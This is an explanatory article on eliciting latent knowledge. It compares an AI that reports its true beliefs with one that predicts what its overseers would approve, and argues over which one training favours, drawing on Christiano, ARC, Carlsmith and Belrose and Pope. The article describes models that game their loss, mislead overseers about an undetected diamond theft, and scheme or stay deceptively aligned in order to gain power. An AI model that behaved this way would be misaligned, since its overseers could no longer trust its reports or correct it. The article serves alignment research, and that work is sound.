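# Accurate prediction versus predicting what overseers would approve: which policy is simpler to learn

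## The two policies and why training cannot tell them apart

Accurate prediction and approval prediction are two policies an AI system could learn when trained to answer questions. Under accurate prediction, the system reports its best estimate of the truth. Under approval prediction, it gives the answer it expects its human scorers would give or rate best. People can score only the answers they can check, and on those the two policies agree as long as nobody makes a mistake. They differ on questions where the scorers are wrong or can't check the answer, which are mostly the questions that make a very capable system worth consulting.

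The wider problem, called *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), is how to train a model to report what it knows about things its overseers cannot observe. An *overseer* is the person or process whose judgments supply the training labels or rewards.

A *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training means showing the model inputs, measuring how bad its outputs are, and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce that measure, called the *loss*, usually by gradient descent. The *training distribution* is the range of inputs the model meets during training and how often each kind appears. A *policy* is the whole rule the trained model follows to turn inputs into outputs, and *generalization* is what that rule does on inputs from outside the training distribution.

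*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these terms with an automated weather reporter. The model receives a question along with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and its policy determines its answer to every combination of these inputs. If the temperatures in training average 10°C, a low training loss does not guarantee good answers about a country that averages 20°C. Whether the sun was shining is an *uncheckable question*, because no instrument in the example records sunshine, so the developers cannot compare the answer with the truth or make the loss depend on that comparison. The model may still have a good guess, because sunshine affects temperature and a capable model will have a *world model*, a part that represents what is happening and what will happen.

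### The naive training strategy

In a 2021 post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the plan that most people would try first, which he calls the naive training strategy. A developer trains one model to do a practical task, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world, like why Alice just wired $1,000 into an account or what Bob is thinking right now. The developer picks questions that humans can answer reliably, trains the model on the human answers, and then also asks it the ones they can't.

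The questions are about the world, not the model's reasons for acting. If the model buys a stock because it expects a merger, the developer wants to hear about the merger and about the extensive talks between executives over the past month that led the model to expect it. The model should answer questions using all the information it uses to do the task well.

The hope is that honest answering is natural to learn because there is some simple way to translate the model's picture of the world into natural language. But predicting how a human would answer may also be natural to learn, especially if the task already requires predicting people. Christiano reported that a large fraction of the optimists he had met among machine-learning researchers expected smart enough models to generalize to honest answering, but that many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the entire project.

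The *accurate-prediction policy* answers every question with the model's own best estimate of the truth. Christiano's 2021 posts call it the intended policy, later work on ELK calls it the direct translator, and Friedl et al. call it the honest agent. The *approval-prediction policy* answers every question with the answer the overseers would give or rate best. The same sources call it the instrumental policy, the human simulator and the evaluation simulator, respectively.

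*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, another of Christiano's 2021 posts, breaks each policy into parts. Both contain much the same world model. The accurate-prediction policy adds a *translation*, which maps the model's internal representation of the world to answers in human terms. The approval-prediction policy adds knowledge of the process that generates the training data, and answers by predicting what that process would produce. Suppose the world model correctly predicts that somebody will blackmail Alice tomorrow. When asked about it, a model with the accurate-prediction policy mentions the blackmail, while a model with the approval-prediction policy mentions it only if the people who label the data would have found out.

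Adding more training examples does not separate the two policies, as Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains. Suppose a language model says that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The trainer marks that answer wrong and marks "nothing, that's just superstition" right. The model might then learn to call everything a superstition, including the danger of sticking a fork in an electrical socket. One more example about sockets would rule that out. But no example the trainer can write would rule out the policy of saying what the trainer thinks is true, because the trainer marks answers according to their own beliefs.

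Training cannot tell the two policies apart even when every label is correct. Friedl and his co-authors describe a model that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether computer code works. If all the labels are right, predicting whether the code is correct and predicting what the engineer would say are both optimal in training, but they differ on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. (If some of the labels are wrong, predicting what the engineer would say does strictly better.) When the loss is equal, the outcome depends on the learning method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer one policy over another when both fit the data equally well.

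### The SmartVault

The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in December 2021. The report describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which uses sensors and actuators to protect a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the actuators, so an AI operates them.

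The central part of that AI is a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera will record if the SmartVault carries out those actions. Humans judge whether predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then tries many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage scores well. The humans don't need to understand the actions themselves, many of which are far too complicated for them to follow.

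The search can also go wrong, because some sequences of actions keep the diamond in place while others swap it for a fake or feed a false picture to the camera. If the footage looks the same, the search does not favor the honest plan. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and his co-authors did not want safety to depend on having enough cameras to catch every trick a powerful planner can find.

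The developers' alternative is to question the predictor, which must have represented the tampering somewhere to forecast so accurately what the camera would record afterward. They attach a second output, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter by the naive strategy, in which a weak AI operates the vault so that humans can understand everything that happens, and the humans label the answers. The weak AI sometimes tampers with the sensors, but only in obvious ways.

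The reporter's answers to the question about the pedestal then run as follows.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Accurate-prediction policy | Approval-prediction policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens in plain view | The robber, then the photograph | No | No |
| A robber takes the diamond and alters the video feed without a visible trace | The diamond | No | Yes |

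Training covers the kinds of case in the top two rows, where the two policies give the same answers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) explains that the footage in the bottom row is identical to the footage in the top row, so a reporter that works from the footage must give the same answers in both. A reporter with the approval-prediction policy also defeats the purpose of asking, because its answers will raise no alarm if the search procedure again picks a plan that fools the camera.

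Christiano and his co-authors make the two reporters precise by supposing that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. The two nets need not share any variables. The predictor's might record what occupies each point (x, y, z) in space, while the human's has one variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". Translation for this variable is easy enough, since it only requires finding the diamond among the points and seeing which of the human's categories its location falls under.

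A related post by Christiano, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, writes the human side as a formula. Let s be a possible history of the world in the human's terms, O(s) what the human would observe in that history, and ω what the human in fact observes. An idealized human answers a question q with

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

In words, the human works out how probable each history is given the observations ω and uses those probabilities to answer the question. The approval-prediction policy computes the same quantity, but uses the predictor's forecast of the footage as ω. The accurate-prediction policy computes Answer(q, T(z)), where z is the predictor's internal state and T is the translation. The policies differ only because undetectable tampering changes z but not ω, so they cannot be told apart on training examples where ω already determines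 the answer.

Christiano and his co-authors admit that they have no formal definition of what a predictor "knows", and they rely on clear-cut cases. In such a case, the question is about something concrete, the two candidate answers are very different, and some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact in question. That tracking must also be part of why the model achieves a low loss. A predictor that forecasts a picture of a diamond because it has computed that a fake will sit on the pedestal clearly meets these conditions.

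Christiano and his co-authors acknowledge that real models do not reason with tidy Bayes nets. They chose the example as a worst case to show that the naive strategy can fail, and it gives no estimate of how often it would. They say only that it is "not obvious" which reporter gradient descent would find.

### What overseers can reach, and what counts as honest

Christiano calls the facts at stake *inaccessible information*. A fact is accessible if overseers can check it directly, or by transfer, if the simplest model that gets the checkable facts right also gets this one right. All other facts are inaccessible. Alice's next words are accessible, because anyone can wait and hear them. Her thoughts are inaccessible even if a model predicts her words by representing her thoughts in detail, because nobody can check a claim about her thoughts and the model would need additional machinery to describe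 them.

The answer to a question can be accessible even if nobody can check it. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, an explanatory post on Christiano's idea, gives the example of a long-term hurricane forecast that people might test by extrapolating from a trusted short-term weather forecaster. If that works, the long-term forecast is accessible by transfer, though nobody could check it at the time. Using the naive training strategy means betting that the model's knowledge about uncheckable questions will transfer in the same way.

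Humans may still be unable to check an answer even when they receive the same data as the model. Friedl and his co-authors describe a drone that navigates with a camera and with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The human operator also receives the LiDAR feed, but as a cloud of points that a person can't interpret. The shapes of nearby objects are *latent* for both the operator and the drone's AI, meaning that neither observes them directly, but the AI may have much better guesses. The problem arises whenever something is latent for whoever is asking, whether or not it is latent for the model.

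This makes it necessary to distinguish truth from honesty, as Friedl and colleagues do in their definitions. An answer about some variable Y is *truthful* if it states the actual value of Y. It is *honest* if it states the value that is most probable according to the model's own beliefs, given what the model observes. A weather reporter that believes yesterday was sunny and says so is honest even if the day was cloudy. If it instead says "cloudy" only because it expects the developers to think so, its answer is truthful but dishonest.

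The accurate-prediction policy is honest in the sense that the model gives its best estimate. That estimate can be wrong, so even a model with large gaps in its knowledge can follow the policy. Overseers can't see the model's beliefs directly, but they can reward answers that are true as far as they can tell and hope the model learns to be honest. The definitions also assume that the model and the overseers use the same variables. If they don't, as when a predictor represents only points in space, we need a translation between the two sets of variables before we can say what an honest answer would be.

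### Three forms of approval prediction, none of which needs a motive

The approval-prediction policy covers at least three different rules, and the literature slides between them.

One policy is to work out what a person would conclude from the available evidence and give that as the answer, as the human simulator does in the SmartVault example.

Another version is to predict the recorded label, meaning the entry that ends up in the training set, whoever or whatever put it there. Usually that entry is the human's answer, but if a clerk mistyped the answer or an intruder edited the file, the model would predict the altered entry instead. Christiano uses this version in his account of the parts of each policy, where the model only has to locate, within its world model, what gets inserted into the training data.

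The last is to choose the output that will be rated best, which Christiano calls gaming the loss function. It does not depend on imitation, so it still works under changes to the scoring rule that would defeat plain copying. In a comment under *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, one reader observed that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and that matching the wording a human would choose requires a fairly good understanding of how the human thinks. Imitation therefore rewards modelling the human even when the facts are beyond dispute. Christiano replied that developers should drop imitation and penalize only answers that are unambiguously worse than some alternative. Christiano and colleagues later turned this into a procedure that generates a second answer and gives the first a loss of 1 if it is clearly worse than the second, and 0 otherwise. An honest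 answer in unusual words is then not penalized. But the overseers still decide what is clearly worse, so a model that picks whatever they will rate best still gets a perfect score.

Copying humans and seeking the best rating from them can lead to different outputs. *Introduction to inaccessible information* gives the example of a model that correctly predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream today, because Bob refuses it every third day. The explanation "He refuses on cold days, and today is cold" is false but sounds more convincing. A model that copies humans offers the explanation a human would have come up with, while a model that seeks the best rating offers the one humans will find most convincing, which may be one no human would have thought of. Under some scoring rules the difference disappears. In the formal model of Friedl and his co-authors, the evaluator gives a score of 1 to an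 answer that matches its own best guess and 0 to any other, so copying the evaluator is the same as seeking its best rating. They prefer the term "evaluation simulator" to "human simulator" because the evaluator may be a process that does not reduce to a human's assessment.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that it is misleading to think of the human simulator as lying, because it has no aim of looking good to anyone. It reasons about the footage for itself, much as a human would, without using the predictor's internal information. On this view, it misses the undetectable theft because training on human-level questions did not teach it to do better, and developers should want a reporter with the right structure, one that reads the predictor, more than one with the right objective. The argument works well for copying but less well for the other two forms, since a rule about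 labels or ratings has to represent the labelling process somehow and may use the full world model to do so. Even so, a model can forecast a rating the way it would forecast the wind, without having any purpose that the rating serves.

In *deceptive alignment*, a model has acquired a goal that conflicts with the training objective, and it behaves well in training so that the training process will not modify that goal. Christiano notes that the approval-prediction policy is closely related, but says he is often considering models that game the loss function for its own sake and not to gain influence. After training, a deceptively aligned model may stop giving approved answers once they no longer serve its goal, whereas an approval predictor should keep giving them, including to the question about the diamond. Christiano and his co-authors expect the same techniques to apply to both problems,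 because in each case developers need a way to favour an honest policy over another policy with the same loss.

### How the idea developed

Christiano introduced inaccessible information and the instrumental policy in a 2020 essay, which asked whether a model fine-tuned on questions with uncheckable answers would learn to articulate what it believes or to answer strategically. His 2021 post on teaching models to answer honestly proposed a repair to the naive strategy, which he labelled "very much work in progress". He described the naive strategy itself in a later post. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, by a researcher who had worked on the proposal with him, listed numerous problems with the proposal and patched some of them.

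In his earlier posts, Christiano worried mainly about a model that reuses the knowledge about humans already present in its world model. The ARC report concentrates instead on a reporter that learns to simulate humans on its own, on the grounds that this needs fewer assumptions and is probably harder to prevent. The report also acknowledges a predecessor, Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger", which discusses essentially the same failure but puts more weight on errors in the training data.

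In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for solutions, received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. The distinction between the direct translator and the human simulator is still in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from it to develop a method that trains language models under several levels of oversight.

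## Why predicting the overseer can be the simpler thing to learn

Most arguments about which of the two policies training will find assume that the learning method's inductive bias favors simpler policies. They usually measure simplicity by *description length*, the number of bits needed to specify a policy. A *simplicity prior* gives a policy of L bits a starting weight proportional to 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight.

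Christiano and his colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that honest answering is simpler to learn than approval prediction, even though an honest model only has to state the best estimate it already has. Discussions often conflate the two reasons. The *reuse argument* is that a model that can already predict people has to learn almost nothing more to predict approval. The *bounded-complexity argument* applies even if the model knows nothing about people beforehand. It is based on how the complexity of each policy grows as the model becomes more capable.

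### The reuse argument

*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) starts with a model M that answers only checkable questions, such as what Alice will say next. Explaining Alice's thoughts would take extra machinery on top of M, but predicting approval takes much less. The modified model replaces each question Q with "What answer to question Q will make the person training me happiest?" and passes that to M. M can answer the new question because the trainers' scores are also checkable.

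Christiano's 2021 post on teaching models to answer honestly compares what each policy must add to their shared world model. If that world model is good, it already covers the people who label the data and how their labels are recorded. The approval-prediction policy then needs only a pointer to one fairly simple thing inside the world model, what gets inserted into the training set. The accurate-prediction policy needs a set of rules for translating the internal representation into natural language, and the meaning of natural language contains a lot of incompressible information.

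Much of that information is redundant. People use words correctly most of the time, so a model that predicts people well enough already contains the meanings of words. Under the accurate-prediction policy, the model stores the information its task requires for predicting people, then stores the meanings of words again in the translation. The approval-prediction policy avoids this duplication by getting the meanings from the information used to predict people. Christiano left open whether the translation could be written more compactly, but he saw no clear way to do so without bringing back the approval-prediction policy's faults.

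The argument applies only to capable models. A weak model understands its scorers poorly, so if it tries to predict what they would approve, it does so badly and has a higher loss than an honest model would. Christiano expected this disadvantage to be gone by the time the model reaches human level.

### What the figures imply

To make the comparison concrete, Christiano supposed that the world model takes N = one trillion bits, the translation 10,000 bits and the pointer 1,000 bits. He made these figures up for illustration. Under the simplicity prior, the ratio of the two starting weights is

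2^−(N + 1,000) / 2^−(N + 10,000) = 2^9,000,

or roughly 10^2,709 to 1 in favour of approval prediction. The trillion bits cancel because both policies pay them. The remaining difference of 9,000 bits is less than a hundred-millionth of the length of either policy, and it still decides the outcome, because the prior responds to the absolute number of extra bits and not to the proportion.

More generally, if the translation takes t bits and the pointer p bits, the odds in favor of approval prediction are 2^(t−p), which is even when t = p. In Christiano's example, the translation would have to shrink tenfold, to 1,000 bits, to reach that point. The odds change very quickly around it, from 1,024 to 1 for approval prediction at 1,010 bits to 1,024 to 1 against it at 990 bits.

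This makes it easy to misread 2^9,000 as a forecast, when it is the odds assuming that the description lengths are as stated and the learning method follows the prior. Someone who accepts the prior but sees a 30 percent chance that the translation is shorter than the pointer should put the chance of getting the accurate policy at about 30 percent, however lopsided the odds are in the other 70 percent of cases. Christiano's own estimates were similarly moderate. Discussing whether trained systems would generalize in some intended way, such as being friendly, he said he often argued for a probability of at least 25 or 50 percent if people really try, and was equally happy to argue to optimists that it was at most 50 or 75 percent.

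In ordinary machine learning, a handicap of 9,000 bits would hardly matter, because data would overcome it. Suppose one policy predicts the right answers to a set of yes-or-no questions with certainty while its rival can only guess. Each label then supplies one bit of evidence, and about 9,000 labels cancel the handicap. That is a small dataset. After training on labels y₁, y₂ and so on, the odds become

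2^(t−p) × P(y₁ | approval) / P(y₁ | accurate) × P(y₂ | approval) / P(y₂ | accurate) × …

When a question is checkable and its label is correct, both policies predict that label, so training on any number of such questions leaves the odds between the policies unchanged. Only questions on which the policies disagree could change the odds. On those questions, the overseers either have no label to give or give the answer they believe, which is what the approval-prediction policy predicts, so a mistaken label moves the odds further toward approval prediction. Uncheckable questions therefore make the prior very important, because a bias that a few thousand examples would normally overcome can persist through any amount of training.

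### The bounded-cost argument

The ELK report instead considers a reporter that has to learn to imitate a human from scratch. It must specify the human's entire Bayes net, a method of inference, and a way to extract the footage and actions from the predictor. That may be a lot to specify, but the amount depends only on the human, so it stays the same even if developers train a predictor a hundred times larger.

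Translating the predictor's model into human terms may keep getting more complicated as the predictor grows. Christiano and his co-authors give the example of a reporter that has to say how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the room as rigid bodies, the rule for finding people among them may be fairly short. If it represents molecules, the rule needs another layer, and it needs still more for atoms and then for fields. They see no obvious upper bound on how complicated the translation could get, so at some size of predictor it should exceed the fixed complexity of imitating a human, even if the reporter only answers one narrow kind of question. They concede that the example is unrealistic and can't be extended forever, since the physical world has finite complexity.

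They also describe the opposite intuition, that approval prediction is the longer policy. On this view, a translator only has to define how each human concept is represented in the predictor. A simulator has to contain the concepts and all the relationships among them, because it reproduces a person's reasoning from the footage to a conclusion. To say whether the diamond is on the pedestal, a translator needs a rule for finding diamonds. A simulator has to model how a person weighs the look of the pedestal, what robbers tend to do, and how likely a camera is to show something false. Translation has the greatest advantage when the reporter answers a single question, since the translator then needs only a few concepts while the simulator still needs nearly the whole human model.

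### Which assumption decides between them

Let h be the complexity of specifying a human from scratch. The opposing intuition depends on how t compares with h, while the reuse argument depends on how t compares with p. Both can be right, each under a different assumption about what the predictor already contains.

| What the predictor is like | Cost of approval prediction | Cost of accurate prediction | Shorter policy |
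|---|---|---|---|
| It already models the overseers well | p, a pointer | t | Approval prediction, if t exceeds p |
| It has no model of the overseers, and its concepts are close to human ones | h, fixed | t, small | Probably accurate prediction |
| It has no model of the overseers, and it is very large and unlike human thought | h, fixed | t, large and perhaps growing | Approval prediction, once t exceeds h |

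Suppose that specifying a human from scratch takes a million bits and the translation takes 10,000. The accurate policy is then shorter by 990,000 bits. If the predictor already contains a model of the human, and pointing to it takes 1,000 bits, the accurate policy is longer by 9,000 bits. So the answer depends more on whether the predictor's own task already requires a model of the overseers than on the exact length of the translation. A model that forecasts what people will say or buy already contains much of what is needed. Because a model that only predicts how proteins fold does not, the case for approval prediction there has to rest on the growth of t.

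In his post on mismatched world models, Christiano gave a reason to think that h might be small even without reuse. The human's model and the predictor's model describe the same world, so a learner that already has the predictor's model needs fewer bits to specify the human's. The accurate policy has to specify a translation instead. The predictor's model and the translation together mostly determine the human's model, so specifying either the translation or the human's model gives the learner much of the other. The comparison therefore depends on which of the two takes fewer bits to specify. People arrived at their picture of the world roughly by looking for simple models that predict well, and a learner that prefers simplicity is good at finding such models. Nothing similar makes the right translation easy to find, so the human's model could well take fewer bits. Christiano called the argument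 shaky and thought that even if it were correct, there might be simple ways around it.

### Could the translation be short?

One way to resist both arguments is to show that t cannot get very large, and Christiano suggested an upper limit. On the ELK report's informal definition, a predictor knows a fact only if its computation uses that fact to lower its loss. If the predictor can find and use the fact, a reporter should be able to do so with no more complexity than the relevant part of the predictor, plus an amount that depends only on the human's model. So there is some hope that translation can't be more complex than the predictor's own use of the knowledge.

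This ceiling matters for whether developers could practically train an honest reporter, but it rises with the predictor's complexity, so the accurate policy can still be more complex than a model of the human, whose complexity is bounded. Christiano gave the example of a reporter with 0.1 percent of the predictor's complexity. He was talking about computation, but the same reasoning works for bits. For a world model of one trillion bits, 0.1 percent is one billion bits, a thousand times the million bits supposed above for a human. The ceiling also covers only what the predictor uses. A predictor may represent the position of the diamond and the boundaries of the vault without computing whether the diamond is inside the vault. That calculation is trivial, but other questions may need much more work on top of what the predictor has represented, and the ceiling does not limit that extra work.

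A more optimistic reply is that any system that predicts the world well may end up with something like the human concepts "diamond", "person" and "theft", because these categories summarize a lot of useful information. Alignment researchers call the general form of this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it is right, the translation is mostly a list that matches words to things the model already represents, and the list may not need to be longer for larger models. That would remove the main support for the bounded-cost argument.

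A list matching human concepts to the predictor's variables would not necessarily defeat the reuse argument, because the list itself takes bits to specify. In a predictor with 10^13 variables, a size that Christiano and his co-authors mention when they discuss penalties on computation, picking out one variable takes about 43 bits. If every human concept corresponded to exactly one variable and the learner had to specify each match separately, 23 concepts would use up the 1,000 bits that Christiano allotted to the pointer, and about 230 would use up the 10,000 bits of his translation. Ordinary language has far more concepts than that. The list could take fewer bits if the matches followed a pattern that let the learner infer most of them from a few. A reporter built for one question might also need so few concepts that its list would take fewer bits than the pointer.

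Christiano and colleagues thought it possible that large language models mostly use human concepts, and also possible that at least some of their processing is alien and has no short explanation. They worried less about a predictor that represents the world in terms of atoms than about messy mismatches that people wouldn't recognize as abstractions. They also imagined a predictor that forecasts the long-run behaviour of societies from unfamiliar principles about the spread of ideas, without representing what any individual believes. Each principle might summarize the world well, but translating them into statements about individuals would still take real work.

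Language pretraining raises a further difficulty for Christiano's figures. Developers now usually start with a model that has already learned to predict an enormous amount of text, then train it to answer questions. Such a model has had to learn how words relate to the things they describe. If it learned the translation during pretraining, the later training doesn't have to teach it again, and the 10,000 bits for the translation may shrink to almost nothing.

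However, pretraining also makes approval prediction simpler to learn. The text comes from people, and a model that predicts it has to predict what people with various beliefs would write. An English sentence could pick out either policy for such a model: "say what is true" or "say what the person checking this will think is true". If pretraining cut both of Christiano's bit counts a thousandfold, to 10 bits for accurate prediction and 1 bit for approval prediction, the odds for approval prediction would fall from 2^9,000 to 2^9, or 512 to 1. Those odds still strongly favor approval prediction, but quite small differences in the training procedure might reverse them, and nobody has measured whether approval prediction still takes fewer bits after pretraining.

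Pretraining text can only teach translation for things that people write about, so this objection is weaker in the cases ELK is mainly about. If a model trained on video or laboratory data detects a pattern no one has noticed, no sentence in that text shows how to report it. Christiano and his co-authors thought models might become harder to understand as they surpass human abilities. If so, they wrote, it will become increasingly unclear whether models "are using words to directly explain their own beliefs" or are predicting what a human would say.

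### Learning to answer before learning about overseers

Comparing the lengths of two finished policies leaves out the many intermediate models that training goes through, and a policy learned early might last. In an exchange with Christiano about how models generalize, one sceptic argued that early in training a model will know little about what its overseers know, or even that they exist, and may lack the concept of a reward. Following the overseers' instructions would then be the more natural thing to learn.

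Christiano's account of a weak M supports this up to a point, since a model that can't yet predict its overseers can't lower its loss by trying to. If the labels contain no mistakes, a model that has learned to answer honestly incurs no penalty for continuing to do so. Gradient descent changes a model only where a change lowers the loss, so an honest policy that already fits the training data could survive long after the model becomes able to predict its overseers.

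Whether a translation learned early survives depends partly on when the world model stops changing. The translation fits the concepts the model had then. If the model later replaces them with better and stranger ones, it has to revise the translation, and by then it may have a detailed model of the overseers that is simpler to use instead. Mistakes in the labels would also push gradient descent away from the translation and toward predicting the overseers.

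Christiano replied that he thought existing models were already responding to quirks of the labelling process and could build simple models of how people evaluate them. A pretrained model has read a great deal about people, their errors and their methods of evaluation before anyone trains it to answer questions, so it may even learn in the reverse of the order the sceptic described. In the SmartVault design, developers also train the predictor before they attach a reporter. The order-of-learning objection is therefore strongest for a system that starts from nothing and learns about the world while it learns to answer questions.

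### Gradient descent does not count bits

All the odds above assume that training selects policies by description length. A reader of Christiano's 2021 post objected that it doesn't. The reader argued that comparing description lengths makes sense for a learner that narrows down a finite list of hypotheses, or draws hypotheses at random and rejects those that fail. But gradient descent adjusts continuous parameters in small steps, so it can't jump to a shorter policy in a distant part of the parameter space.

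Christiano's post already contained a substitute. It treated training as an attempt to fit the data while keeping the final parameters θ close to their initial values θ₀, with a penalty that grows with the squared distance between them. Another reader pointed out that such a penalty amounts to a Gaussian prior, a bell curve centred on θ₀. If σ is the width of the curve, and d is the distance from θ₀ to the nearest parameters that implement a given policy, then the odds for approval prediction are roughly

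exp[(d²_accurate − d²_approval) / 2σ²].

In this version, a policy is simple if the model can reach it through a small change from its starting parameters. The reuse argument still roughly holds, because existing machinery may need only a small adjustment to serve a new purpose. The figures of 10,000 and 1,000 bits do not apply here, because a policy with a short description in some programming language may still require a large change in parameters. Which policy is simpler now depends on the starting parameters, which is another reason pretraining matters.

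In reply to a related comment, Christiano said he was not committed to the simplicity prior being good. He assumed only that the learning method had allowed the model to learn something humans didn't understand. This weak assumption leaves room for learning methods that favor accurate prediction over predicting the overseer.

Experiments have established that gradient descent is much more likely to reach some models than others with the same training loss. Belrose and Pope (2024) collect several in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. In one, Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained bad image classifiers by adding a loss term that rewarded poor performance on separate validation data. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training set and no better than chance on new images. Their parameters were often close to those of normally trained networks, yet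 normal training avoided these bad solutions and reached 98.5 percent accuracy on the test data.

Belrose and Pope also cite evidence that wider networks, which can represent more functions, usually generalize better than narrow ones and never worse. A preference for few parameters can't explain that. They add that networks tend to learn low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. They also say that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which may make long chains of reasoning hard for them to implement. Belrose and Pope use these tendencies to argue against deceptive behaviour in general, and do not apply them to the two policies for answering questions.

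The low-frequency bias does not clearly favour either policy. Approval prediction is smoother as a function of the camera footage, because identical footage always gets the same answer, but it may be rougher as a function of the predictor's internal state. Suppose two thefts differ only in whether the faked video flickers for a moment. An approval predictor would output "gone" for the diamond if the video flickers and "safe" if it doesn't, while an accurate model would output "gone" in both cases. Smoothness over the internal state seems more relevant, because that state is the reporter's input, but it favours accurate prediction only if the two thefts produce similar internal states. The bias toward shallow computation looks more favourable to accurate prediction, since working through a person's reasoning seems to take more steps than looking up a fact. That advantage disappears if translating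 the internal state into an answer requires a long computation, or if the predictor has already forecast the person's reasoning.

Good performance on test data doesn't establish which policy a network has learned either. Belrose and Pope conclude that deep learning is strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want, and point out that it would not be economically useful otherwise. They are right about the cases people can score. But a model that predicts approval also passes every test whose answer key comes from its overseers, including tests on questions it never saw in training. Successful generalization shows that networks learn something broader than the training examples, but it is consistent with both policies.

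### The dispute over counting and simplicity

Belrose and Pope were answering a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on *scheming*, a close relative of deceptive alignment. A schemer behaves well in training because good behaviour will help it gain power later. Carlsmith considered a *counting argument* for expecting schemers. A schemer can get high reward with almost any long-term goal, whereas other models need fairly specific goals. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore do well in training, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

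Belrose and Pope respond with a counting argument that leads to a false conclusion. They take a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all 992 examples. Almost all of them give nonsense on other pairs, so if training picked among them at random, a network would essentially never learn to add. In practice, networks do generalize to new sums. Belrose and Pope blame the false conclusion on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possibility equal probability when we know of no reason to favour any.

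Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he put more weight on a looser version of the argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so without a further reason to think training would avoid them, the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight. He admitted that this was "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope answer that people once had the same loose intuition about networks memorizing their training data, and that experience has refuted it. One reader objected that overfitting is rare partly because researchers spent years finding methods that avoid it, so today's success doesn't show that the earlier worry was unreasonable.

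*counting arguments in ai safety*, a later post on the same dispute, uses Bertrand's paradox to explain the problem. The paradox involves a triangle with equal sides whose corners lie on a circle, and a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if we pick two random endpoints on the circle, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles there, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere in the disk. The question has no answer without a sampling process, and the same is true of the share of possible minds that have some property.

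A commenter replied that some process does sample AI systems, even if we are unsure what it is, and that under almost any candidate process only a tiny fraction of minds would be friendly. The post's author responded that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still accepted that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers actually train the systems.

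Unlike these counting arguments, Christiano's arguments compare two particular policies and give a reason why one should be easier to build, so rejecting the principle of indifference does not refute them. Belrose and Pope's criticism of a second argument in Carlsmith's report does affect them. That argument is that schemers may be more likely because their goals can be simpler, and Belrose and Pope object that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means having a short description in a language that gives short codes to likely hypotheses, then calling a hypothesis simple just means calling it likely, and we can't use our intuitions about simplicity to work out which hypotheses are likely. If it means whatever neural networks are biased toward learning, then researchers have to find out what that is by experiment or theory.

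The number 2^9,000 in Christiano's example is therefore not evidence by itself. The 1,000 bits and the 10,000 bits are lengths in an unspecified language, and the choice of language could change both. The comparison is informative only to the extent that real networks contain a usable model of their overseers and that training connects the output to that model more readily than it builds a translation. Experiments could test both claims.

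### Flint's reply: stop relying on search

Some people accept Christiano's argument and conclude that developers should not choose models by their outputs at all. Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) describes an imaginary world where people have machine learning but have never discovered Newton's laws. They train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts the planets' positions accurately far into the future. To learn what laws it has found, they also train it to write an explanation. Because they don't know the laws, they can reward an explanation only for being short and plausible, so they get a model that is good at writing short, plausible explanations.

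Flint sees this as a general problem with designing things by setting up an evaluation and searching a large space for something that scores well. He contrasts this with how people make chopsticks or aeroplanes, where the designer understands why the thing should work. He argues that to tell whether a model is honest, we have to look inside it and check that it runs an honest algorithm. Christiano had also suggested in his essay that even a crude understanding of what a policy is doing might be enough to distinguish the two policies, but he knew of no concrete proposal for getting it. One commenter doubted Flint's example because ancient astronomers predicted positions in the sky without Newton's laws, and a network might do the same, in which case it would have no hidden knowledge of gravity to extract.

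Looking inside a system supplies evidence other than labels, which changes the situation the odds formula describes. Designing a system by hand is a more drastic remedy, and it may not remove the problem. Another commenter, who works on an AI architecture with a handwritten, readable learning algorithm, said inaccessible information is still a very hard problem there. The designers may understand every part of the system when they switch it on, but once it has learned from a book, it contains knowledge they did not put in.

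Christiano replied to Flint that the success of design in other fields was a reason for hope, but that search was badly outperforming design in AI. He thought design might catch up if AI systems eventually do the designing. Meanwhile, he saw his job as preparing for the worst case with search, and said he would fall back on design if that preparation looked hopeless enough.

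## What can be proved: flawless and flawed feedback

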